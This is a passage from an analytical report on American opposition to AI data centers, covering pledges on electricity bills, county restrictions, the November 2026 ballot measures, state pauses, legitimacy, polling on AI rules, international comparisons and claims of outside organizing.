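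The result can't be applied directly to the United States, where the large technology companies are domestic. Germans may also be readier to weigh a project's terms. *Majority of the population supports the expansion of data centres in Germany*, a survey from the internet industry association eco, found that basic support there remains high despite concerns about energy and water. Americans could still care who runs a data center as well as what it costs them, but their preferences would probably depend on trust rather than nationality. When Global Strategy Group asked whom voters trusted to look out for them on new data centers, clean energy companies came out 18 points ahead and AI companies 27 points behind. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that offered Americans the same data center, with the same bills, run by either a public utility or a technology company.

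### Why an adequate promise can fail

Two months after the White House signing, only 9% of the voters in the Rainey Center's poll knew that companies had signed the pledge, so it could not have changed the minds of most of them. After hearing about it, 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

People who have heard a promise may still not believe it. Jarrett Catlin, a policy adviser at the technology trade group TechNet, said the industry needed to work out how to convince the public that "promises made are going to be promises kept." Even a binding tariff may not convince them, because it is a contract between a utility and a technology company, and voters distrust both. In Global Strategy Group's question, utilities and technology companies each came out 18 points behind, while local elected officials came out 11 points ahead. The same protection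 might be more convincing if a mayor had negotiated it and could show residents how to enforce it.

Bills can also rise for reasons unrelated to data centers. Nationally, electricity prices rose 6.1% in the year to April 2026, or about $9 a month on a $150 bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). An aging grid and a shortage of power plants contribute to such increases, and voters who told Global Strategy Group that their utility costs were rising most often blamed the price of gas and oil. But 48% of voters in a March poll believed that temporarily halting data center construction would lower electricity prices, according to Third Way's *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices*. If bills keep rising after a company has promised to protect customers, those voters will probably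 conclude that it broke its word.

North Carolina may soon provide an example. On November 16, its regulators revised the terms for large data centers and, in the same set of orders, let Duke Energy's two utilities there raise their rates by an average of 3.7% and 3.4% a year for two years (EconoTimes, *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff*, 2026). Some of Duke's most vulnerable customers face larger increases than the rest (Turner, *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan*, 2026). The new terms may protect households from costs later on, but they will see higher bills in January.

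Residents can't see the benefit of cost protection on their bills, because it is a charge they never receive. Some newer tariffs include a "hold-harmless" test, which requires a utility to show that its existing customers aren't subsidizing large new ones. If regulators published the calculation and its assumptions every year, a suspicious resident could at least ask her consumer advocate to check the figures.

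## What refusing a data center does to the project and to AI

Residents who don't believe a company's promises about their bills can still try to stop the data center. Some also hope that enough refusals will slow AI down or push governments to regulate it. Most of the evidence so far is about how refusals affect data center projects.

Miklian, of the University of Oslo, has compiled the fullest record. He merged four public sources, including federal air-permit files, into a list of 2,191 data center projects. He matched these with 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted by October 2026, all but 69 of them that year.

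Most of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions don't seem to have been reacting to a project of their own. 256 had none on record, though some of those may have had a developer whose plans were still confidential. Still, 27% of counties with a project on record adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of the rest.

After a developer announced a project, councils tended to act soon or not at all. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. For six months, starting with the month of the announcement, the monthly rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than in comparable counties, which adds up to roughly one extra county in ten. After that, the difference fell to less than half a point a month.

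Miklian concludes that opponents do best if they act within those six months, before permits and contracts commit the developer to the site. That is plausible, but the pattern in when councils act doesn't show that acting early works better. Early news coverage of a project didn't lead to more restrictions. Of the 82 counties where journalists had covered a project by the time it was announced, 11 adopted a restriction over the next five months, compared with 10 of the 82 counties without such coverage.

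### Whether restrictions stop construction

Miklian knew the county and announcement month of 898 projects, 110 of which were in counties that adopted a restriction within the six-month period. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of those 110 and 47% of the others.

Much of that gap is due to the age of the projects. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so those 86 had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank from 31 points to about 8. The 95% interval runs from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the restrictions may have prevented a lot of construction or none.

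The evidence on cancellations is no clearer. Developers canceled 22% of the projects in counties with early restrictions and 9% of the others. But they dropped ten of the 24 canceled projects in restricted counties before the council acted, and six more in the same month it acted. Restrictions could have caused at most 14 of the 24 cancellations, and problems with money or power may explain some of those.

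The strangest result concerns protest. Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand, but he found the reverse.

| Projects in counties that | Projects | Started by October 2026 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted early, after recorded opposition | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1 point fewer starts |
| Restricted early, with no recorded opposition | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20 points fewer starts |
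| Did not restrict early | 788 | 370 (47%) | (comparison group) |

The difference between the two groups of restricted projects is about 19 points, and its interval, from 7 to 31, excludes zero.

Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight but also protects the project, because many moratoria cover only new applications. Birmingham's pause worked this way, and so did one in Independence, Missouri, which exempted a Nebius project already under review. If Miklian is right, protest is most common around projects that a moratorium would no longer cover.

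Other explanations are possible. A speculative proposal with no power and no tenant may attract little protest and would probably never have been built anyway. Some opposition may also have gone unrecorded, since Miklian found that the counties where the gap was largest had less local media. Officials who restrict data centers on their own initiative may be more determined to keep them out than officials who do it to satisfy protesters. The group has only 39 projects, too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the data give opponents no reason to think that protesting backfires.

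The study probably understates what a restriction does to a project it covers. Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, but many of the restrictions were city or township rules, which don't apply to the rest of the county. The Independence project counts as restricted even though the city exempted it. At least two of the 18 projects that had started were under construction before the restriction passed. Later data will help, because only 15 of the restricted projects have a full year of records so far.

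### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states voted on 42 ballot questions about data centers, by Miklian's count. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won every one, with between 60% and 88% of the vote. Voters approved 29 restrictions and rejected 13 proposals to permit or support data centers. Ten of the questions were advisory, but some of the others, such as four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, decided what would happen at particular sites.

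Party made little difference. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to election results, 29 had voted for Trump in 2024. The restrictive side won 80% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Harris had won 65%.

Press reports give different totals of ballot measures on data centers. CNBC counted 41 in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Greenwood's Newsweek article *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) reports that the election site Ballotpedia also tracked 41 and found that the restrictive side won 40. The research firm Redbud Consulting counted 45, again with one win for the industry, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026). In all of these reports, the exception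 is Harwood, North Dakota.

The lists can mostly be reconciled. The ten states in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) include North Dakota and Wisconsin, whose measures weren't limited to data centers. The one in Harwood, North Dakota, covered large industrial projects, and Wisconsin's requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Miklian counted only questions specific to data centers, so he probably left both out. That would reduce the 41 measures to 39, which is also his number of places, and counting Wilmington's four questions separately would bring the total to 42. The match could be a coincidence, and Redbud's total remains unexplained.

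Harwood's vote was also weak evidence of support for data centers. The town of about 940 people voted 325 to 105 against the measure, which would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It would not have affected the campus that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because of the cost of the reviews to a small city and its possible effect on other businesses. He denied that the vote was a referendum on data centers. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Rogelberg that residents had learned of the campus about three weeks before construction began. Hankey had signed a non-disclosure agreement two months before that.

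These results can't show how an average town would vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, so most were in places where opponents had already organized. But the margins were about what national polls would predict.

### State pauses, vetoes and preemption

Local governments get their powers from the state, so a state can halt data centers everywhere within its borders or stop towns from halting them. New York was the first to impose a halt, through an order Governor Hochul issued on July 14. It covers new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts and gives officials time to study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that large projects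 seeking grid connections in the state, including data centers, total more than 12 gigawatts. Maine's legislators had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers.

Texas then paused far more capacity. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid and halted approvals until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He said he was concerned about the grid's reliability. Developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the most power the Texas grid has ever supplied at once, so most of those projects were never going to be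 built.

Gov. Abbott's pause on data center approvals in Texas could delay about 300 large data centers but left out many other projects (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). The state's grid operator had already planned to audit some of the proposals (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). By November 18, state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026).

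States can also side with developers through preemption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to decide. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking within the city. Six months later the legislature took that power away from cities, and Abbott signed the law. Michigan's milder 2023 law for wind and solar power lets developers of large projects apply to a state commission if local rules are too strict. Miklian counts 438 state bills on data centers, but that total isn't limited to bills that would reduce local power. If refusals become common enough to threaten the industry, preemption is probably its strongest response, but legislators would be overruling towns that had just voted three to one.

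The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction nationally, but in July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Navy has asked companies to bid to put data centers on its bases, according to *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, February 2026). A county zoning board usually has little say over what happens on a military base. Congress could go further and let a federal agency approve data centers over local objections, as it did decades ago for interstate gas pipelines.

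### Where refused projects go

A developer that one town rejects can try another, as CRG did when it moved on from St. Charles to Festus. Nobody has traced what happened to refused projects in general, which Miklian identifies as a gap in the research.

A company that can move usually has power over officials who want its investment, because they are afraid it will leave. As Miklian points out, threatening to leave doesn't work on people who want the company gone. This makes it easier for a town to refuse a data center, but the refusal may do little to AI, because the company can train the same models on a campus in the next county.

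Developers still have many places to try. Of the 703 counties on Miklian's list that have at least one project, 514 had no recorded restriction by October. Clark and Halsey argue that the biggest companies barely need new places, because they prefer to expand campuses they already have. In their view, local opposition mostly hurts smaller companies, and the main obstacle for the biggest is getting connected to the grid.

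Suppose a region can connect 5 gigawatts of new data centers a year and developers have proposed 20 gigawatts. If towns refuse 5 of those gigawatts, the utility connects other projects in the queue, and the region still adds 5 gigawatts. Refusals would reduce the total only if they left fewer than 5 gigawatts to connect, or if they blocked projects that already had power and no other project was ready to use it. The second case does happen. For example, the Chicago developer Maxx Kossof described sites with power that were worthless without zoning approval.

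Clark and Halsey cited Heatmap's count of 25 projects that ended in 2025, up from six in 2024. They may have underestimated the opposition, because they wrote in February and local governments have adopted hundreds of restrictions since. Grid delays and local opposition also overlap, because people fight power lines too. In Maryland, landowners have opposed a proposed 67-mile transmission line that critics say would mainly serve Virginia's data centers.

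### What a zoning vote can't govern

Even a refusal that permanently stopped a data center would not change the rules for AI. A zoning board has no authority over what data a company trains on, how it tests a model, or who may use it. Residents could still use AI models on their phones.

Refusals also don't target AI precisely. Trapnell reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The limit applies both to companies that train the most advanced models and to those that run hospital software or stream films. It doesn't affect data centers already operating, including more than 200 in Ohio.

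Refusing a data center therefore does very little to address a fear of a particular use of AI, such as automated hiring or surveillance. If refusals reduced the total amount of computing, they could partly address the concern that companies are building AI too quickly, whatever its use.

### The case that refusals add up

Campaigners can reasonably answer that refusals should be judged together, not one at a time. The first hundred may only move projects around, but each one leaves fewer places with enough land, power and goodwill. Counties that acted before any developer arrived remove alternatives in advance. Even Loudoun County voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. On this argument, a company will eventually have to accept a worse site, pay a town more or wait.

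There is little evidence on cost. The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A one-gigawatt AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars to build and fill with chips, so even the high estimate adds only about 1%. A company might pay that without changing its plans. The delay could matter more to competing companies, because several months is long compared with the time between new models.

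*Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reports that $130 billion of projects stalled in a single quarter. The figure indicates how often opponents are winning, at least temporarily. It is weaker evidence of how opposition affects AI, because a stalled project may resume, shrink or move, and some might have failed without opposition.

Delay also helps only if someone uses the time. New York's officials are studying the grid, water, air and climate, and the Texas audit concerned electricity, so neither pause will produce rules for AI models. Halting construction for a year might make companies readier to accept rules in return for permits, because it shows them that a government can stop them from building, but no state has made such a trade.

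The campaigners' best evidence is that candidates who criticized data centers won elections. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act, defeated Abbott in November. James Talarico won a Senate seat there after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." A poll there the month before found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reports. Voters had many other reasons to choose these candidates, but politicians who saw the results are unlikely to think supporting data centers is safe.

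Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and other companies are responding to the opposition by trying to rebrand data center construction and offering perks to host communities.

But politicians have mostly promised action on data centers, through moratoria, higher electricity charges and fewer tax breaks. The fight over fracking in New York shows what such measures can achieve. After scores of towns had passed bans or moratoria, the state banned fracking altogether in December 2014, citing risks to health. Campaigners got what they asked for, and nobody has fracked New York's part of the Marcellus shale since. But companies kept drilling the same rock across the border in Pennsylvania, and American gas production rose by more than 40% over the next ten years. If AI follows that pattern, opposition will keep new data centers out of some states without reducing the amount of AI in the country.

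### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a national record of how much data center capacity companies switch on each quarter and of every project that a town refused. For each refusal, the record would need to include the project's size in megawatts, whether it already had power, and whether the company built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later. The table shows what researchers should expect to see.

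| Measure | If refusals are slowing AI | If the grid sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity switched on nationally | Falls short of what the grid could connect | Matches what the grid can connect |
| Refused projects | Mostly disappear, or return a year or more later | Mostly reappear elsewhere within months |
| Available power connections | Some go unused for lack of an approved site | Companies use nearly all of them |
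| Price of renting AI chips | Rises in the months after many refusals | Has no relation to refusals |

Even then, a low national total wouldn't by itself show that refusals were the cause, because a shortage of chips or money could also hold back capacity. Companies could also build abroad, which would lower American capacity without slowing AI, so the record should include the same companies' projects in other countries.

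Comparing counties, as Miklian did, can't replace this national record. Suppose two groups of counties would each have gained ten data centers, but restrictions in one group push four of its projects into the other. Researchers would then count six in the restricted counties and 14 in the others. They would correctly find a large local effect, but the country would still have 20 data centers. Measuring the effect on AI requires counting the refused projects that nobody built elsewhere and the months lost on those that moved. If a one-gigawatt campus opens nine months late, its owner loses nine months of computing, but the final total doesn't show the delay.

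## What the opposition says about the legitimacy of AI

Local refusals of data centers might show that Americans don't accept what AI companies are doing, which would matter even if the companies built every refused campus somewhere else. Brookings calls the debate over AI "a referendum on democratic accountability itself." But the ballot questions were narrower. Voters in Conneaut, Ohio, decided whether to allow data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and didn't vote on AI itself.

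### Legitimacy, popularity and social license

The political theorist David Beetham set out three conditions for legitimate power in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). People must gain and use the power according to established rules. The rules must rest on beliefs that the powerful and everyone else share, such as who is entitled to decide and whose interests a decision should serve. The people under that power must show their consent through actions such as voting or signing a contract.

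Power can meet these conditions for legitimacy and still be unpopular. Most people dislike paying taxes but accept that a legislature may set them, and people who voted against a mayor still pay the city's parking fines. Power can also be popular without being legitimate, as when a town likes a factory whose owner bribed the council.

"Social license" means the informal consent a community gives to a company operating nearby. Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, popularized the phrase in 1997, a year after waste from a mine the company partly owned poured into a river in the Philippines. The community can withdraw its consent at any time, for example by blocking the road to a mine that has all its permits. A social license covers only one operation in one place. The mayor of Ellendale, North Dakota, thinks the data center there has been good for the town, but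 that doesn't settle whether a few companies should decide how fast AI advances.

### What people could be refusing

Someone who opposes a data center could be rejecting the building, the companies behind it, or the way the country is deciding about AI. The evidence is strongest that people reject the building. The restrictive side won every local question specific to data centers in November, so the projects lacked a social license in those towns. Those votes don't settle whether an approval would have been legitimate, because a person who opposes a rezoning may still accept losing. Some people in Festus did not accept it and tried to recall the mayor. National polls measure whether people want a data center nearby, which doesn't show whether they would accept an approval they disagreed with.

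In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), voters considered Big Tech more dangerous to the country than government. Yet people tend to like the individual firms. Masley points out that even Facebook has a net favorability of 13 points, and that more Americans have a favorable view of it than of NATO. Both can be true, since people can like a company's service without wanting the company to hold so much power.

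The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to measuring views on legitimacy, because it reports a poll of likely voters on who should lead in setting safety standards for advanced AI. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 62% wanted the federal government to lead and 24% wanted companies to.

Polls about AI itself are a better guide to whether people accept how the country is making decisions about it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing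 too slowly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar result for the use of AI, and also that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate the technology. Many people evidently object to the pace that companies have set but don't trust the federal government, which is best placed to change it.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked them, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three public options add up to 61%, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 62% for government-led standards, but none of the three has the backing of more than about a quarter of voters.

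Growing opposition to data centers is poor evidence that AI lost legitimacy this year, because a majority already thought AI was moving too fast before most of the country turned against data centers. Dissatisfaction with the pace of AI was about the same in October as in February, though Pew and AP-NORC worded their questions differently. Over roughly the same period, from February to August, opposition to a nearby data center rose from 51% to 75% in Heatmap's polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) also found that views of AI held steady while local opposition grew.

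### Using AI while voting against its buildings

Americans are using AI more as they turn against data centers. The share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Between March and December 2025, voters' support for a data center near their home fell from 37% to 23% in Change Research's polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured.

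Whether using AI counts as consenting to it depends on the kind of legitimacy one means. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished pragmatic legitimacy, which an organization earns by serving its audience's interests, from moral legitimacy, which it earns when people think it is doing the right thing. Growing use of AI suggests that people find it useful, which is a kind of pragmatic legitimacy. Use is much weaker evidence of moral legitimacy. An employee may use a chatbot only because her manager expects it. People may also want limits on something they use, as many daily drivers want lower speed limits.

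A rezoning vote also can't show which AI policy people want, because support for a policy depends on the alternative, and the vote only offers a choice between this building and no building. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about the same temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems with two different alternatives. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the measures.

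Surveys that let people choose several policies produce no clear winner either. In June, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let adults choose as many as they liked. The most popular, a tax whose revenue would go to the public as a dividend, got 39.9%, and only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Bondi Partners' *Americans agree AI data centers are a problem* (2026) also found no clear preference about where to build data centers. Two thirds of Americans agreed that the build-out would put too much pressure on local grids, water supplies and household bills. They rejected sending data centers to allies such as Australia, yet fewer than half backed keeping AI infrastructure in the United States.

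### The poll that attached AI rules to a data center

If people oppose data centers because they want rules for AI, adopting those rules should reduce their opposition. The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing this, in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. It asked them three times to choose between two approaches to data centers in their community, with a different pair each time. The table shows the results from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), leaving out voters who were not sure.

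| The two options | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow with no AI rules / do not allow | 21% / 57% | 19% / 63% | 30% / 49% |
| Allow with AI guardrails / do not allow | 47% / 38% | 44% / 44% | 54% / 29% |
| Allow with AI guardrails / allow with no AI rules | 73% / 6% | 72% / 8% | 76% / 6% |

The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) emphasizes that the share who would refuse a data center fell from 57% to 38% when rules were attached. It concludes that opposition depends more on whether data centers "come with rules" than on the buildings. The institute's own numbers don't support that, because the share who refused a data center with rules was still two thirds of the share who refused one without them.

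The release also claims "majority support" for the regulated data center, but only 47% of voters supported it. Its nine-point lead barely exceeds the margin of error on a lead in this poll, which is about eight points. The release adds that majorities of both parties would accept a data center with guardrails, but those figures come from the pairing in which both options allowed the data center. When voters could refuse it, Democrats split evenly.

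A harder problem is that the question bundled the data center with guardrails that voters may want for their own sake. The guardrails would apply to AI systems, not to the site, and the question gave only examples of what they might be, such as rules on safety and transparency, security standards, measures against extreme risks, and retraining for workers. In the same survey, voters preferred mandatory safety measures for advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%. A voter who mildly dislikes data centers but badly wants AI companies to face safety rules would pick the package, because it was the only option that included the rules. If Congress had already passed them, she might go back to refusing the data center.

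The unregulated option had the opposite problem. Voters read that the producers of AI models would face no additional regulation, so some of the 57% may have been rejecting that policy. But several other pollsters who didn't mention rules found at least as much opposition in the same months, so 57% may be a fair starting point. The data center questions also came last, after 22 questions about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Respondents therefore had AI safety in mind more than people at a zoning hearing would.

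A better test would tell a random half of respondents that Congress had already passed the safety rules, then ask everyone about the same local data center. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the rules, since nobody would have to accept the building to get them. Researchers could also attach an equally popular policy unrelated to AI, such as lower drug prices, to the data center. If that also reduced refusals by 19 points, the effect would not be specific to AI rules.

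With those reservations, the poll is some evidence that a minority of opponents would accept a data center in exchange for AI rules, as people who fight data centers to influence AI policy would predict. But it can't distinguish these opponents from people who just liked the rules. The share who still refused, 38%, is close to the 41% whom Sagatelova and Becker found opposed to data centers that would use no water and add nothing to bills. If these are mostly the same people, neither offer would change their minds, but if they are different people, a data center that came with both would have much more support than either poll suggests. No pollster seems to have offered both together.

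### Other countries

People in other countries also worry about AI, so comparing countries gives a rough check on whether that worry produces opposition to data centers. Public First calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment," based on a survey that, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*, 26% of Americans supported building more data centers, compared with roughly a third of people in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria.

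By that measure, Americans differ a lot from Indians but not much from Western Europeans. The larger difference seems to be in how many people are actively opposed. In the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI, 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 21% to 32% of people in European countries, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

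The same survey found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. If the range for European countries includes Britain, Britons are nearly as negative about AI as Americans but at most half as likely to dread a data center near them. A low opinion of AI would then not be enough to produce American levels of opposition. Other conditions in the United States would have to contribute, such as the number of projects, rising electricity bills, or local boards' power to reject proposals.

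Party politics may also help explain the American difference, much of which Public First's slides attribute to Democrats. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that about 37% of Trump voters in the survey wanted more data centers, slightly above the average for British, German and French voters. Since Trump has promoted the build-out, some Democrats may be judging him as well as AI.

German opinion looks like the clearest contrast to American opinion, but the most favorable figures come from polls that industry paid for. In a YouGov survey for an alliance within the association eco in June, 50% of Germans supported expanding data centers in their region and 11% opposed it. Silicon Saxony's *A Majority Is Open to Having Data Centers in Their Own Backyard* (2026) reports that in a later survey for the digital industry association Bitkom, 66% would view a new data center in their own community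 positively and 25% negatively. Public First's much lower figure for Germany came from a question about building more data centers, which press reports describe as AI data centers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025) commissioned a survey in Germany, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and Britain in which 72% backed a measure that would allow new data centers only on certain conditions.

In the Bitkom survey, 88% of the same Germans thought that data centers use too much energy, so many must believe that and still welcome one, a combination that is hard to find in American polls. Germans may see more benefit in data centers, since 82% considered them part of the country's basic infrastructure, like roads or water.

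German support may also reflect a lack of experience with large data centers. Eco acknowledges considerable resistance to projects in the towns of Groß-Gerau and Maintal, and few Europeans have faced a proposal as large as the new American campuses. Americans were also more supportive in March 2025, when 51% of voters in Change Research's poll favored a data center in their area.

### Rival readings of the opposition

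Industry groups mostly treat the opposition as an obstacle to progress that better explanation could remove. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, compares data centers to the highways that made the automobile useful, and warns that a country can't lead in AI while opposing them. Meta spent more than $6 million in late 2025 on a folksy advertising campaign in eight states and Washington, D.C. (Fortune, *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one*, 2026). Opposition kept rising afterward, but this is only slight evidence that advertising doesn't work, because a campaign of that size could hardly have reversed a national trend. The industry's best evidence is that beliefs about water and bills changed along with opposition in 2026, which suggests that these beliefs affect opposition.

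The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* goes further, attributing the hostility mostly to "misinformation and social panic". It points to Loudoun County, which has hosted data centers for decades without noticeable harm. Some widely repeated claims are false, including the 267% rise in electricity prices that Masley traced. But the charges in PJM's region are real, and Loudoun's board voted in September to pause new applications.

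In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Garimella (2026) accepts that the facts through 2024 mostly favor the industry, but argues that if the most common complaints have the weakest factual support, the anger must come from somewhere else. That doesn't follow, because people can be sincerely angry about something that isn't true. His stronger point is that towns put up with dirty factories because many families lived off them, while a data center employs too few people to create a local constituency that would defend it. He also sees the industry as trapped, because companies say they need to build data centers to deliver AI's benefits, but the public won't consent to them until it sees those benefits.

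Populists on the left and right see the opposition as a revolt against the concentrated power that Senators Warren and Hawley have warned about. On the left, Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* cites a poll in which 62% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 73% of independents thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. The poll shows agreement across parties about data centers, but people thinking only of their electric bills could have given the same answers. The Fox News result on Big Tech and the trust ratings of AI companies fit the populist reading better, though the popularity of Amazon and Google is harder to reconcile with it.

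Safety advocates such as the AI Policy Institute read the opposition as a demand for rules on AI. Large majorities do say they want rules when pollsters ask about AI directly, but the advocates' evidence that this demand drives opposition to data centers is mainly the June poll. Masley, who shares their fear of advanced AI, thinks AI plays a smaller and more indirect role. He says people's opinions of AI are too mixed to give them a reason to check whether the bad things they have heard about data centers are true.

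### Claims of outside organizing

Some critics say that national groups have manufactured the opposition. The most detailed case is *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), by Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports energy development. It documents real coordination. In December 2025, Food and Water Watch organized a letter from more than 230 groups demanding a national moratorium, and Senator Sanders endorsed one nine days later. A Food and Water Watch organizer said that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea." In Wisconsin, environmental groups published a 34-page toolkit that trains residents to monitor permits, pitch stories to reporters and come to hearings in coordinated clothing.

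The report has thinner evidence that outsiders supplied the residents' complaints. It treats phrases such as "millions of gallons" in Virginia and "6 million gallons per day" in Georgia as signs of a common script, but anyone worried about water would use them. The large anonymous grants it traces to Food and Water Watch went to the group as a whole in 2023, two years before the group called for a moratorium. Power the Future concedes that the residents are real and their concerns about water and power bills are legitimate. It also quotes an organizer in a heavily Republican Georgia county who avoids mentioning carbon emissions because "we'd alienate people." He was fitting his message to what his neighbors already cared about.

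The timing of the shift in opinion doesn't clearly show whether organizers caused it. Opposition to a local data center doubled in Change Research's polls between March and December 2025, mostly before the national campaign began. The steepest rise in Heatmap's polls, from 51% to 71%, came after Food and Water Watch launched its "Stop Data Centers Now!" campaign in January 2026. Organizers may well have sped up a change that was already under way.

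Claims of Chinese influence have weaker support. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity costs. The accounts posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. In a wider report, OpenAI (2026) found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. This finding is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if the public saw the opposition as foreign.

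X later announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about data centers and American energy policy. The researcher Renée DiResta warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," and cites a Clemson University researcher who found that the network had essentially no audience. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes another researcher who says that domestic actors lead the online conversation. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, even a critic who said Beijing was using bots to magnify the anger called the movement otherwise "organic."

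Outside help doesn't make a town's refusal less legitimate. Under Beetham's conditions, a vote expresses consent or refusal even if outside groups helped with the campaign, and developers also bring in lawyers and consultants. False information is a more serious problem, because it may lead people to choose differently than they would if they knew the facts. A voter who rejects a data center because she believes it will raise her electric bill by 267% has still rejected it, and the council should respect that. But the developer would have a fair reason to correct the figure and ask her again.
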